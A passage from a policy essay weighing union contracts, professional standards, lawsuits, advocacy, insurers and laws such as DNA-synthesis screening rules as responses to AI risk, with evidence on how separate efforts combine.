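In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news outlet Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union. Politico had published AI-written summaries of live political events and offered subscribers AI-written reports, without the 60 days' notice and the human oversight that the contract required. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes a case in which management dismantled its AI tools, and reports that the video game company ZeniMax must notify its union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. An arbitrator can easily establish whether an employer gave notice, but would find it much harder to rule on whether a tool complements someone's judgement.

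Some nurses have a more testable term. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), writes that nurses at South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. In early 2026, more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals in New York City won their first AI safeguards, according to NYSNA's *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*. About 10,500 of them, at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospital groups, approved their contracts on February 11, Fortune (2026) reports.

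By July the union was accusing Montefiore of planning to lay off nurses who review insurance denials and replace them with AI software. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) gives only the union's side. If the accusation is true, the new contract, then less than five months old, had not removed the hospital's financial reason to replace nurses.

Nurses also want protection when they disagree with a machine. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, demands a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge". In the union's 2024 survey of 2,300 members, reported by Healthcare Brew, 29% of respondents said they couldn't override AI with their own judgement, though members with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Preparedness depends on staff catching AI errors, and nurses can't do that if they have no power to correct an automated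 assessment they see is wrong.

### Teachers and the companies that sell to schools

American teachers' unions have negotiated directly with AI companies. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York affiliate announced a safety and privacy standard with Microsoft. AFT (2026) presented it as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules. Anthropic signed in November, and AFT (2026) expects the agreement to make the standard enforceable in thousands of schools.

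The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars companies from training AI on data from pupils or teachers, even after removing names, with one narrow exception for safety. The agreement lasts two years, and the academy can end a company's participation if the company commits a serious breach and doesn't repair it in time. People must also remain responsible for teaching and for decisions with a major effect on pupils, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* (何, 2026).

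The standard covers only products designed mainly for education, so it does not protect a pupil who confides in a general-purpose chatbot at home or a school that uses ordinary office software with an AI assistant. A company could also decline to renew after two years. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, seems aware of this weakness. She hopes the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law", according to Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*.

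### A compulsory standard for surveyors

Professional bodies mostly issue advice on AI, but the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has had a binding standard for its members and regulated firms worldwide since March 9, 2026. Surveyors value property and inspect buildings, so an AI error that they miss could leave a family with an unsafe house or too large a loan. Members and firms must keep a register of AI risks, tell clients in writing before using AI for work that it will materially affect, and record why they consider an output reliable.

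A surveyor who ignores the standard risks disciplinary action, and a court may treat the breach as evidence of negligence. This gives the standard more force than the computing codes that most software engineers can ignore. It also helps a surveyor whose boss is rushing her to finish a report, because she can point to a duty that also binds the firm's competitors. It is too early to know whether the standard reduces errors.

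The experience of lawyers suggests that a binding duty will not be enough. Courts and bar associations already forbade lawyers to mislead judges when chatbots arrived. Even so, by the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Many came from people representing themselves, whom no professional rule covers, but many others came from lawyers, most of whom had apparently not checked the material.

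### A mother's lawsuit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit, and a law firm that specialises in harm from social media. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

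Character.AI added some safety features when Garcia sued. A year later it announced a ban on open-ended conversations between its characters and users under 18, which took effect on November 25, 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

Garcia's lawsuit was one of several pressures on the company. Other parents had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. But Garcia's case came first, and it gave regulators and journalists a detailed account of what the product had done. Even with the change, teenagers can lie about their age or move to another service, and a settlement creates no precedent that binds other companies.

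Litigation is one of the few ways a private person can make a developer change its product, but American federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered an injury or face an imminent one. Garcia had standing because her son had died, but someone who fears that a future model will escape control generally lacks it.

### Preparing people for fraud and outages

Charities can warn people before they are harmed. In one of the best tests of this, volunteers at a call centre linked to AARP, the American organisation for older people, phoned past victims of telephone fraud and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher rang the same people and tried a fake scam on them. In 2014 Susanne Scheibe and colleagues reported that people who had received a warning were less likely to accept the fake offer.

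In one experiment, people warned about a particular scam were more likely to refuse it outright than people warned about a different one, but this effect faded within weeks. The effect of the less specific warning faded less. To prepare people for fraud with cloned voices, a local group could therefore teach the general habit of calling the relative back, and repeat the lesson regularly. The experiment predates such fraud, and a voice that sounds like a grandson is probably harder to refuse than a stranger's. But unlike most studies of media literacy, it measured what people did when someone tried to deceive them.

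Local groups can also prepare for outages. The Red Hook Initiative, a community centre in Brooklyn, had set up a small wireless network before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. The network, which residents could not have built during the storm, kept working when other services failed, and as many as 300 people a day used it to contact relatives and find help. A network like this would be just as useful after a cyberattack.

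### People with no special position

Most people have no AI contract to negotiate and no access to a call centre. Several guides on online AI safety forums offer them similar advice: learn about the risks, talk to friends and family, write to political representatives, join a protest, volunteer, and give money. The guides rarely discuss which of these actions work.

There is surprisingly good evidence that contacting representatives can influence how they vote. In a 2015 paper, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole described an experiment in which citizens phoned randomly chosen state legislators in Michigan about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Few people object to stopping bullying, and state legislators get less mail than members of Congress, so the effect on a contested AI bill would probably be smaller. The callers also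 asked for a particular vote on a particular bill, which a letter saying only that AI is frightening does not do.

Protests can work too, if they are large. On April 15, 2009, conservative Tea Party activists held rallies across the United States. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. In the dry places, more people attended, more people voted Republican the following year, and representatives voted more conservatively. Because the weather was a matter of chance, the rallies themselves probably caused the difference. AI protests have been far smaller. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

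The evidence that conversations change people's minds is mixed. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked people about their own experiences instead of reciting arguments. But in 2018 the same researchers combined 49 experiments on American general elections and found that contact from campaigns had no effect, on average, on whom people voted for. Nobody has shown that a conversation about AI risk changes what the listener later does. Talking to an elderly parent about cloned voices is a more modest goal and more likely to succeed.

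Learning, volunteering and giving are harder to judge because their value depends on what follows. Reading about AI protects people only if the reader acts on it. DEF CON Franklin found far more volunteers than water systems to place them in, so a volunteer should first ask whether a group has a task ready. One forum guide urges newcomers to comment on research posts, but a reader sensibly objected that researchers don't need a large number of such comments. A donation can pay for work that volunteers cannot do, such as a lawsuit, but no one has good measurements of how much risk a given sum removes.

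### How broad should the movement be?

Campaigners who want to reduce the most severe risks disagree about whether to recruit people who mainly worry about something else. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued in the spring of 2026 that they should. It reasons as follows:

1. AI companies have far more money and political influence than researchers do.
2. Only large groups, such as voters, workers and customers, can match that influence.
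3. Most people care more about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres than about extinction.
4. A movement that wants their support therefore has to take up those concerns.

In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, which supports the third step. The poll predates the surge of attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the gap may have narrowed. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that people who turn up in organised groups will shape the result.

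The commentator Anton Leicht objects to the fourth step. He thinks campaigners' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. He also fears that a coalition campaigning on many issues would drop the extreme risks when negotiating a law. For example, a proposed ban on new data centres can attract many supporters, but it may do little to make models safer.

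Recent experience offers some support for each side. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety groups had all opposed the ban, and the safety groups could hardly have defeated it alone. But these allies only had to agree to oppose the ban. They would find it much harder to agree on what a law should require, and Leicht expects the extreme risks to be left out at that stage.

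The union contracts also support Leicht's argument. Members bargained for their pay, jobs and patients, and none of the agreements covers loss of control over AI. Even so, a right to review an AI tool before a hospital introduces it would help against a badly controlled agent as well as a badly designed one. Unions and groups worried about loss of control would probably do best to work together on measures like this, which serve both concerns, and campaign separately on the rest.

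The other worry is hostility. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in a public chat run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media applauded it. The year before, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks into the job, after recordings emerged of him calling burning down AI labs a proper reaction. He said he regretted the words.

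Violence would harm its victims and probably damage the cause too. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights movement found that peaceful protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Peaceful disruption seems less risky. After climate activists blocked a London motorway in 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found slightly more public support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, which is plausible but unproven. The suspect in the Altman case had found an organised group, though he seems to have done little in it except post messages.

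### Money, members and the people left out

Much of the organised work on AI safety depends on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article criticises the field as closed and prone to groupthink, although it discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A charity with one large donor may still hesitate to publish a conclusion the donor would dislike, even if the donor never asks for anything.

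The teachers' academy has the opposite problem, because two of its funders, Microsoft and Anthropic, are companies it must now hold to the standard. The standard's terms are demanding, and the unions describe months of hard negotiation, but the academy would risk its own funding by declaring either company in breach. An outside auditor paid from union dues would make the threat of such a declaration more believable.

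Unions funded by dues are independent of AI companies, but they serve their members, whose interests can conflict with public safety. Kaiser has long used software that scans patients' records for signs that they are about to deteriorate, and nurses at a remote centre check the alerts before contacting the ward. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported that patients who triggered an alert were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients in hospitals where the system was not yet running. If a union delayed such a tool for a year to protect jobs, some patients would die who could have lived.

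Yet nurses have good reasons to be suspicious. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in the study. A nurse who resisted that model would have been protecting patients as well as her own time. Unions could distinguish objections that protect patients from those that protect jobs by demanding an independent test before a hospital adopts a tool, and accepting the tool if it passes. A union that still objected after a good result would probably be defending jobs.

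Only 11.2% of American workers are unionised, according to Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge As One Of Workers’ Strongest AI Protections* (2026), so most have no union to make such demands. Those who do unionise may wait a long time for a contract. UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2025* (2026) reports that half of the bargaining units formed in California in 2024 still had no first contract by the spring of 2026. Kresge's *Negotiating Tech* (2025) reviewed more than 500 union contracts and drew its collection of provisions on any kind of technology from just over 175 of them.

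Employers can also reject the AI terms a union proposes. Harvard did so, according to its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which states that the university may use AI "in its sole discretion", though the union can raise concerns in a joint committee. By contrast, Eastern Illinois University agreed in 2026 not to lay off union-represented staff as a direct result of generative AI, according to an AFT toolkit (2026).

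The people AI already harms are often the least represented. Transformer mentions women humiliated by fake sexual images, first-generation college graduates who cannot find work, and workers in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour so platforms can filter it. An American contract does not cover the Nairobi workers, who also have no vote in the countries where most frontier developers are based.

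## Can many separate contributions substitute for public policy?

The contracts, drills and lessons that people have organised so far each protect somebody, but together they leave out many others, such as the workers in Nairobi. Public policy, meaning laws, regulations and public spending, can reach everyone in a country at once. It is also slow, so some people hope that enough separate contributions could do the same job. Their case runs as follows:

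1. Policy on advanced AI will come too late.
2. Much of the harm will land in places that non-government actors run, such as hospitals, schools and software projects.
3. Those actors have the skill and the motive to reduce it.
4. Their efforts add up to the protection that policy would have given.
5. Separate contributions can therefore substitute for policy.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, comes close to this argument. It draws on a literature review, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five tabletop exercises, and identifies three roles for non-government actors. Companies that build or use AI can manage its technical risks. Purchasers, investors and insurers can reward safe developers. Employers, unions, charities and community groups can help people through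 job losses and other shocks. For a small organisation that only uses AI, the study suggests a named executive, a list of AI uses, a quick ranking of the risks and a way for people to override important decisions, which is close to what the invented waterworks did.

Cibralic and colleagues say that such efforts can compensate for gaps in government action "in some cases", which is a weaker claim than the fifth step. Their exercises couldn't have supported a stronger claim. Players took the roles of business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026). Girven, writing in October 2025 about the wider series of RAND exercises, describes two-hour sessions built around nine crisis scenarios. Such sessions can show which options people think of and where they get stuck, but not whether an option would work against a real attack.

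### Late policy and uneven motives

RAND also has evidence that policy will be late. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical with each round. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits and standards as among the least promising.

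These ratings combine how desirable a measure is with how feasible it is, so a low rating doesn't mean the measure would fail if a legislature passed it. The experts answered in January and February 2025. Since then, California has protected some AI whistleblowers and passed laws on AI auditors, and the White House has issued binding rules on synthetic DNA for researchers who receive federal money. Some policy now exists, though it looks late and partial. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that building the institutions to govern very advanced AI takes years, so a government can't make up for lost time at the last minute.

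The claim about motive is true only of some actors. A hospital that loses its records suffers the damage itself, so it has a strong reason to keep backups. A company that sells a dangerous product to a careless buyer may suffer nothing, because the harm falls on strangers. Actors also differ in skill. ISDUS's *Beyond Regulation*, a blog post from a small institute, objects that RAND relies too heavily on organisations that merely use AI, and compares this to giving car buyers "a blueprint to build their own seatbelts".

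### Ostrom and many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gave the best reasons for confidence in separate efforts. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers, herders and fishers who looked after shared resources without a central authority. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September, then moved one spot along each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fisher whose turn it was would confront anyone who cheated.

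Ostrom called a system *polycentric* if it has many decision-making centres that act independently but take account of each other. Such a system can use local knowledge and try several solutions at once, and a mistake by one centre need not spread to the others. A hospital that invents a better paper procedure can use it without waiting for a ministry to approve it, and neighbouring hospitals can copy the procedure if it works.

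Unlike AI developers, the fishers knew who belonged to the group, could see each other's boats and could punish cheats easily. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear membership, monitoring and penalties, and that governments at least respected people's right to organise. She also counted governments among the centres of decision. In a 2009 paper on climate change, she urged cities, companies and households to act without waiting for a global treaty, but warned that some would leave the work to others. Her research is a good reason to start before a law exists, but it gives much less support to managing without one.

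### Three ways in which efforts combine

Whether separate efforts add up depends on the kind of danger. Safety from an epidemic is a *public good*, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions produce such a good.

In the simplest case, contributions add up, as when neighbours each put money towards a street light. In the *weakest-link* case, the smallest contribution determines the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one slice of the coast, and the sea floods everyone through the lowest stretch. In the *best-shot* case, only the most successful contribution matters. If several gun crews fire at a missile heading for a city, the city is safe if any crew hits it.

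Forty independent actors with similar-looking success rates can therefore produce very different results:

| How efforts combine | The 40 actors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They add | Hospitals of equal size, 95% of which prepare | 95% of patients have a prepared hospital |
| Weakest link | Sellers of a hazardous input, each with a 0.95 probability of screening its buyers | All 40 screen only 13% of the time |
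| Best shot | Observers, each with a 5% chance of spotting a danger | At least one spots it 87% of the time |

The last two results come from the same calculation. The chance that all 40 sellers screen is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 0.13. Each observer has a 0.95 chance of missing the danger, so the chance that all 40 miss it is also about 0.13, and the chance that at least one notices is about 0.87.

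Each additional hospital that prepares protects another 2.5% of patients, whatever the other hospitals do. Observers can be useful as a group even if each is wrong nearly all the time. But getting almost all sellers to screen achieves little, because on average two of the 40 don't, and a buyer who knows which two can go to them. Raising each seller's chance of screening from 95% to 99% increases the chance that all 40 screen to 67%. A legal duty that raised each seller's chance to 99.9% would increase it to 96%.

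Hirshleifer thought that people would contribute more readily in weakest-link cases, because nobody on the island can rely on a neighbour's wall. Such cooperation works better in small groups. In experiments that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, people chose a level of effort, and the lowest choice limited everyone's reward. Most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest level, but in groups of 14 to 16 the lowest choice soon fell to the minimum. Sellers of a hazardous input have even less reason to cooperate than these players did, because a seller who skips the checks saves money and probably escapes the resulting harm.

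### When everyone fails together

The sums above assume that the 40 actors fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose all 40 observers learned from the same guidance, which covers only half of the possible dangers. Each observer notices 10% of the dangers covered and none of the others, so each still notices 5% of all possible dangers. But the chance that somebody notices a danger falls from 87% to 49%. A doctor, a teacher and a software maintainer who were trained differently may therefore be more useful than three doctors who attended the same course.

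A shared weakness leaves hospitals' average protection unchanged but makes failures much worse. If all 40 hospitals depend on one backup supplier that fails in one attack out of 20, patients are still protected in 95% of attacks. In the other 5%, every hospital is in trouble at once and none can take another's ambulances.

A shared method improves the result for the sellers. If they all use one screening program that works 95% of the time, all 40 screen successfully 95% of the time instead of 13%. But anyone who can get past the program at one seller can get past it at all of them.

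### Where each contribution fits

| Contribution | How efforts mostly combine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and reporting harm | Best shot | One alert doctor may be enough |
| Public warning by a profession | They add, up to a threshold | More voices help, but a law either passes or fails |
| Teaching | They add | Each pupil who hangs up on a fraudster is safer |
| Keeping hospitals and waterworks running | They add | Each one protects the people it serves |
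| Maintaining shared software | Best shot for finding a flaw, adding for installing the patch | One person can find the flaw, but every machine needs the repair |
| Disclosing a danger from inside an AI company | Best shot | One insider's evidence can inform everybody |
| Refusing to build or release a dangerous system | Weakest link | One willing company is enough |
| Union contracts | They add | Each contract covers one workplace or industry |

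The categories are only approximate. Noticing a danger is a best-shot task, but every step that follows has to succeed. After a doctor suspects a danger, there are four more steps, from the laboratory test to the public response. If each works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. The 87% chance that someone spots the danger then becomes a 57% chance that the public gets a proper response. Hiring more observers would help less than making the later steps more reliable, and a health authority has to do much of that work.

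The table also shows where separate contributions can most plausibly substitute for public policy. Non-government actors can achieve a lot when their efforts add up or when one success is enough, as with most of the preparedness measures. They can achieve much less when one defector can undo everyone else's work, as is usual in prevention at the source.

### A real test: screening orders for synthetic DNA

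Biologists order custom DNA for vaccines, cancer research and much else. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic could also try to order it, and AI may help more people learn what to do with it. Screening means the seller checks both the order and the customer before shipping.

Private companies started the screening of synthetic DNA orders. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private groups developed screening software for sellers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Sellers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 (GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). The US government published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

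This effort looks more successful when measured by capacity than by number of providers. The consortium's members account for most of the world's capacity to make genes, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. The consortium's large share of capacity is less reassuring than it would be if separate efforts simply added up, because a malicious buyer can look for one careless seller.

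Even the sellers that seemed careful mostly failed a test described by Zakaria and colleagues. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material that should have raised concern, and 36 of 38 providers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for the American think tank IFP, notes that experts argued fiercely about the method but unpublished studies support the general conclusion.

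The essay attributes the problem to incentives. Sellers know of no case in which anyone built a weapon from synthetic DNA, and if it happened, investigators might struggle to trace the material to its maker. A seller that checks its customers therefore pays for a benefit that goes to everyone else, while its competitors can charge less. Better tools reduce the cost: in one study, checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 with a human reviewer. But a company that expects no benefit has little reason to pay even $1.18. Many sellers therefore want a law that would also bind their competitors.

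IFP's essay also contains the best objection to treating the problem as a pure weakest link. Suppose a buyer can't tell which two of the 40 sellers don't screen, and a refused order may bring the police. The buyer has a 95% chance of choosing a seller that screens, and may decide not to try. The essay compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it because thieves couldn't tell which cars had the transmitter.

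In the essay's model of a malicious buyer, raising the share of sellers that screen orders from 10% to 20% gains almost nothing. Protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%, and a share of about 70% to 80% reduces the risk meaningfully. These results depend on the checks working well and on buyers not knowing which sellers perform them. The essay was also written by advocates, staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening. Still, even they conclude that voluntary screening won't spread far enough and that governments must require it. If they are right, society can tolerate some sellers not screening, but it needs a law to keep their number low enough.

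### The American rules of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems, which is important because many consortium members failed the earlier test. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

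The federal policy came 15 months after its deadline and has large gaps. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that serve only private customers can ignore the policy, and a later president can change it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would cover more of the market, but neither has become law. California is considering its own requirement, but *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that buyers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules, and that rules without audits or penalties are voluntary guidelines.

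Other countries are no further along. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the European Union expects to adopt a mandatory scheme in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms, and British guidance is still voluntary.

Scientists cautiously welcomed the American policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money it needs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that there are other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply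 chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who run Sentinel Bio's programmes, concede that advances in AI and biology may make screening less robust than they had hoped. Alert doctors and hospitals' paper procedures will therefore remain necessary even if every country passes a good law.

### Compelling information, binding competitors and stopping a release

A government can require a company to hand over documents, but an independent evaluator such as METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. An insider who reveals more relies on whistleblower law for protection. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to supply the basic means of making and applying rules, as well as the rules themselves. Her examples include registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents. With a register of agents, a hospital could find out who is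 responsible for an agent that has entered its booking system, which its staff could not learn through vigilance alone.

Private bodies can do some of this work once the state has given them authority. California passed two laws to allow this in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them on the grounds that they would fragment standards further.

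Some tasks belong to the state because anyone else would break the law by trying them or lack the necessary powers. A charity that studies public records, for example, can't tap a suspect's phone. After exercises about AI and biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Infinite Potential* that the US government develop better intelligence and counterintelligence, among other capabilities.

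Governments can also bind competitors, which voluntary restraint cannot do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was an unusually large sacrifice for a company in a race. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

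That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Rivals can keep training while Anthropic waits, and its own smaller-scale research continues. The estimate comes from a model with debatable assumptions, and it doesn't measure everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to fix a security flaw, the fix is valuable even if the world's most capable model arrives no later than it would have. A visible pause may also make it easier for another company to pause. But one developer's restraint is evidently a weak way to slow the whole field.

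A dangerous model gets out if even one company releases it. If five companies each independently have a 90% chance of holding it back, all five will do so only 59% of the time. A regulator with the power to stop a release could raise each company's chance of holding back by threatening penalties that outweigh the profit. A union or a group of doctors can only make the release more embarrassing or expensive.

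Industry self-regulation has a discouraging record where nobody punishes companies that break the rules. American chemical companies set up a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that its members had been reducing pollution more slowly than similar companies outside it. Apparently, heavy polluters could join to improve their reputation without changing much.

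Public policy has weaknesses too. A national law stops at the border, so a developer may move abroad or a foreign rival may carry on. A government can also write a rule and then fail to fund its enforcement, as Endy fears with NIST. Private efforts should therefore be compared with a realistic policy that has delays and gaps. Even such a policy can do things that volunteers can't. Before the year 2000, for instance, American regulators made every bank show that it was repairing its own computers.

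### The reply from insurers and purchasers

Defenders of private action can answer that the state isn't the only body able to impose conditions. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that skips safety tests, and a hospital group can refuse to buy from it. Cibralic and colleagues give such actors a prominent place. ISDUS suggests a more drastic step: chip designers and cloud companies would deny computing power to developers who reject common standards.

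Insurers offer good precedents. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s because explosions cost them money. More recently, after heavy losses from ransomware, many insurers began requiring customers to use a second proof of identity at login. A small business that had ignored years of official advice might follow it to get a policy.

Purchasers can also influence suppliers in other countries. IFP's essay mentions a German DNA provider that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and that its rules could plausibly affect about half of global orders, since foreign sellers want access to the market. But in the German example, the US government set the condition, since it was paying for the research. The example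 shows that purchasers can change how suppliers behave, and that the purchaser with the most power to do so is often a state.

Insurance can address only some AI risks. An insurer cares about losses it would have to pay, which depends on whether liability law lets someone sue the developer. It also needs to estimate the risk, which is hard for events that have never happened. And no insurer could pay for a pandemic. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited the companies' liability. Insurers may also limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

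Companies can also avoid private conditions if they can do without the insurer or customer that sets them. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost 40 years when an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, after which the state made boiler standards compulsory. A rich AI developer can insure itself, and if one hospital group refuses its product, it can sell to another. Insurers and purchasers can probably raise the average standard a good deal, but they are less likely to influence the most reckless company, whose behaviour matters most in a weakest-link problem.

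### Does private effort weaken support for law?

Private contributions could even do harm if they made a law less likely. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made this argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, while the "s-frame" treats it as a matter of the system of rules and incentives in which individuals act. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on individual remedies, but came to believe that these had mostly achieved little and had drawn attention away from taxes and regulation.

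They also argue that companies encourage the individual view because it spares them from regulation. The oil company BP, for example, encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints. An AI company could similarly pay for lessons on spotting fakes while lobbying against liability for the tools that make them. Simons and colleagues feared that talk of resilience would shift responsibility in the same way.

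Experiments on carbon taxes show that offering people an easier measure can reduce their support for a tax. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Some participants decided only whether to support a carbon tax, while others could also choose a "nudge" that would give households green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, apparently because it offered hope of solving the problem painlessly. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, though people still liked the nudge.

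Seth Werfel (2017) found something similar in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. This group was then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was stronger among those who had done more. Reporting their own efforts seems to have made them feel that households were already dealing with the problem.

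Other research has found little sign that personal action weakens support for policy. In 2019 Alexander Maki and colleagues combined studies of whether one environmentally friendly action affects others, and found that the average effect on support for policy was close to zero. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in 2021 that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. Someone who cycles to work may come to see herself as a person who cares about the climate and vote accordingly. Personal effort can also make an advocate more persuasive. In a 2019 study, Attari, David Krantz and Weber found that people were more willing to support policies recommended by a climate researcher with a small carbon footprint than by one with a large footprint.

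The danger seems greatest when a private measure looks like a complete solution. Apparently no one has run a comparable experiment on AI, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could ask a random half of a hospital's staff to list the precautions they take against AI errors, and then ask everyone whether the law should require independent tests of AI models. Until someone does this, Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests a simple precaution. Teachers of a course on cloned voices can tell people plainly that it will help them deal with fake phone calls but won't make any AI model safer.

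### Doctors and tobacco

Private effort can also make it easier to introduce laws. The voluntary DNA consortium showed that screening was possible on an industrial scale, and its members' complaints about cheaper rivals became an argument for making screening mandatory. The study of baby teeth in St Louis may have helped bring about the 1963 nuclear test ban in a similar way. Tobacco is the longest and best-documented example.

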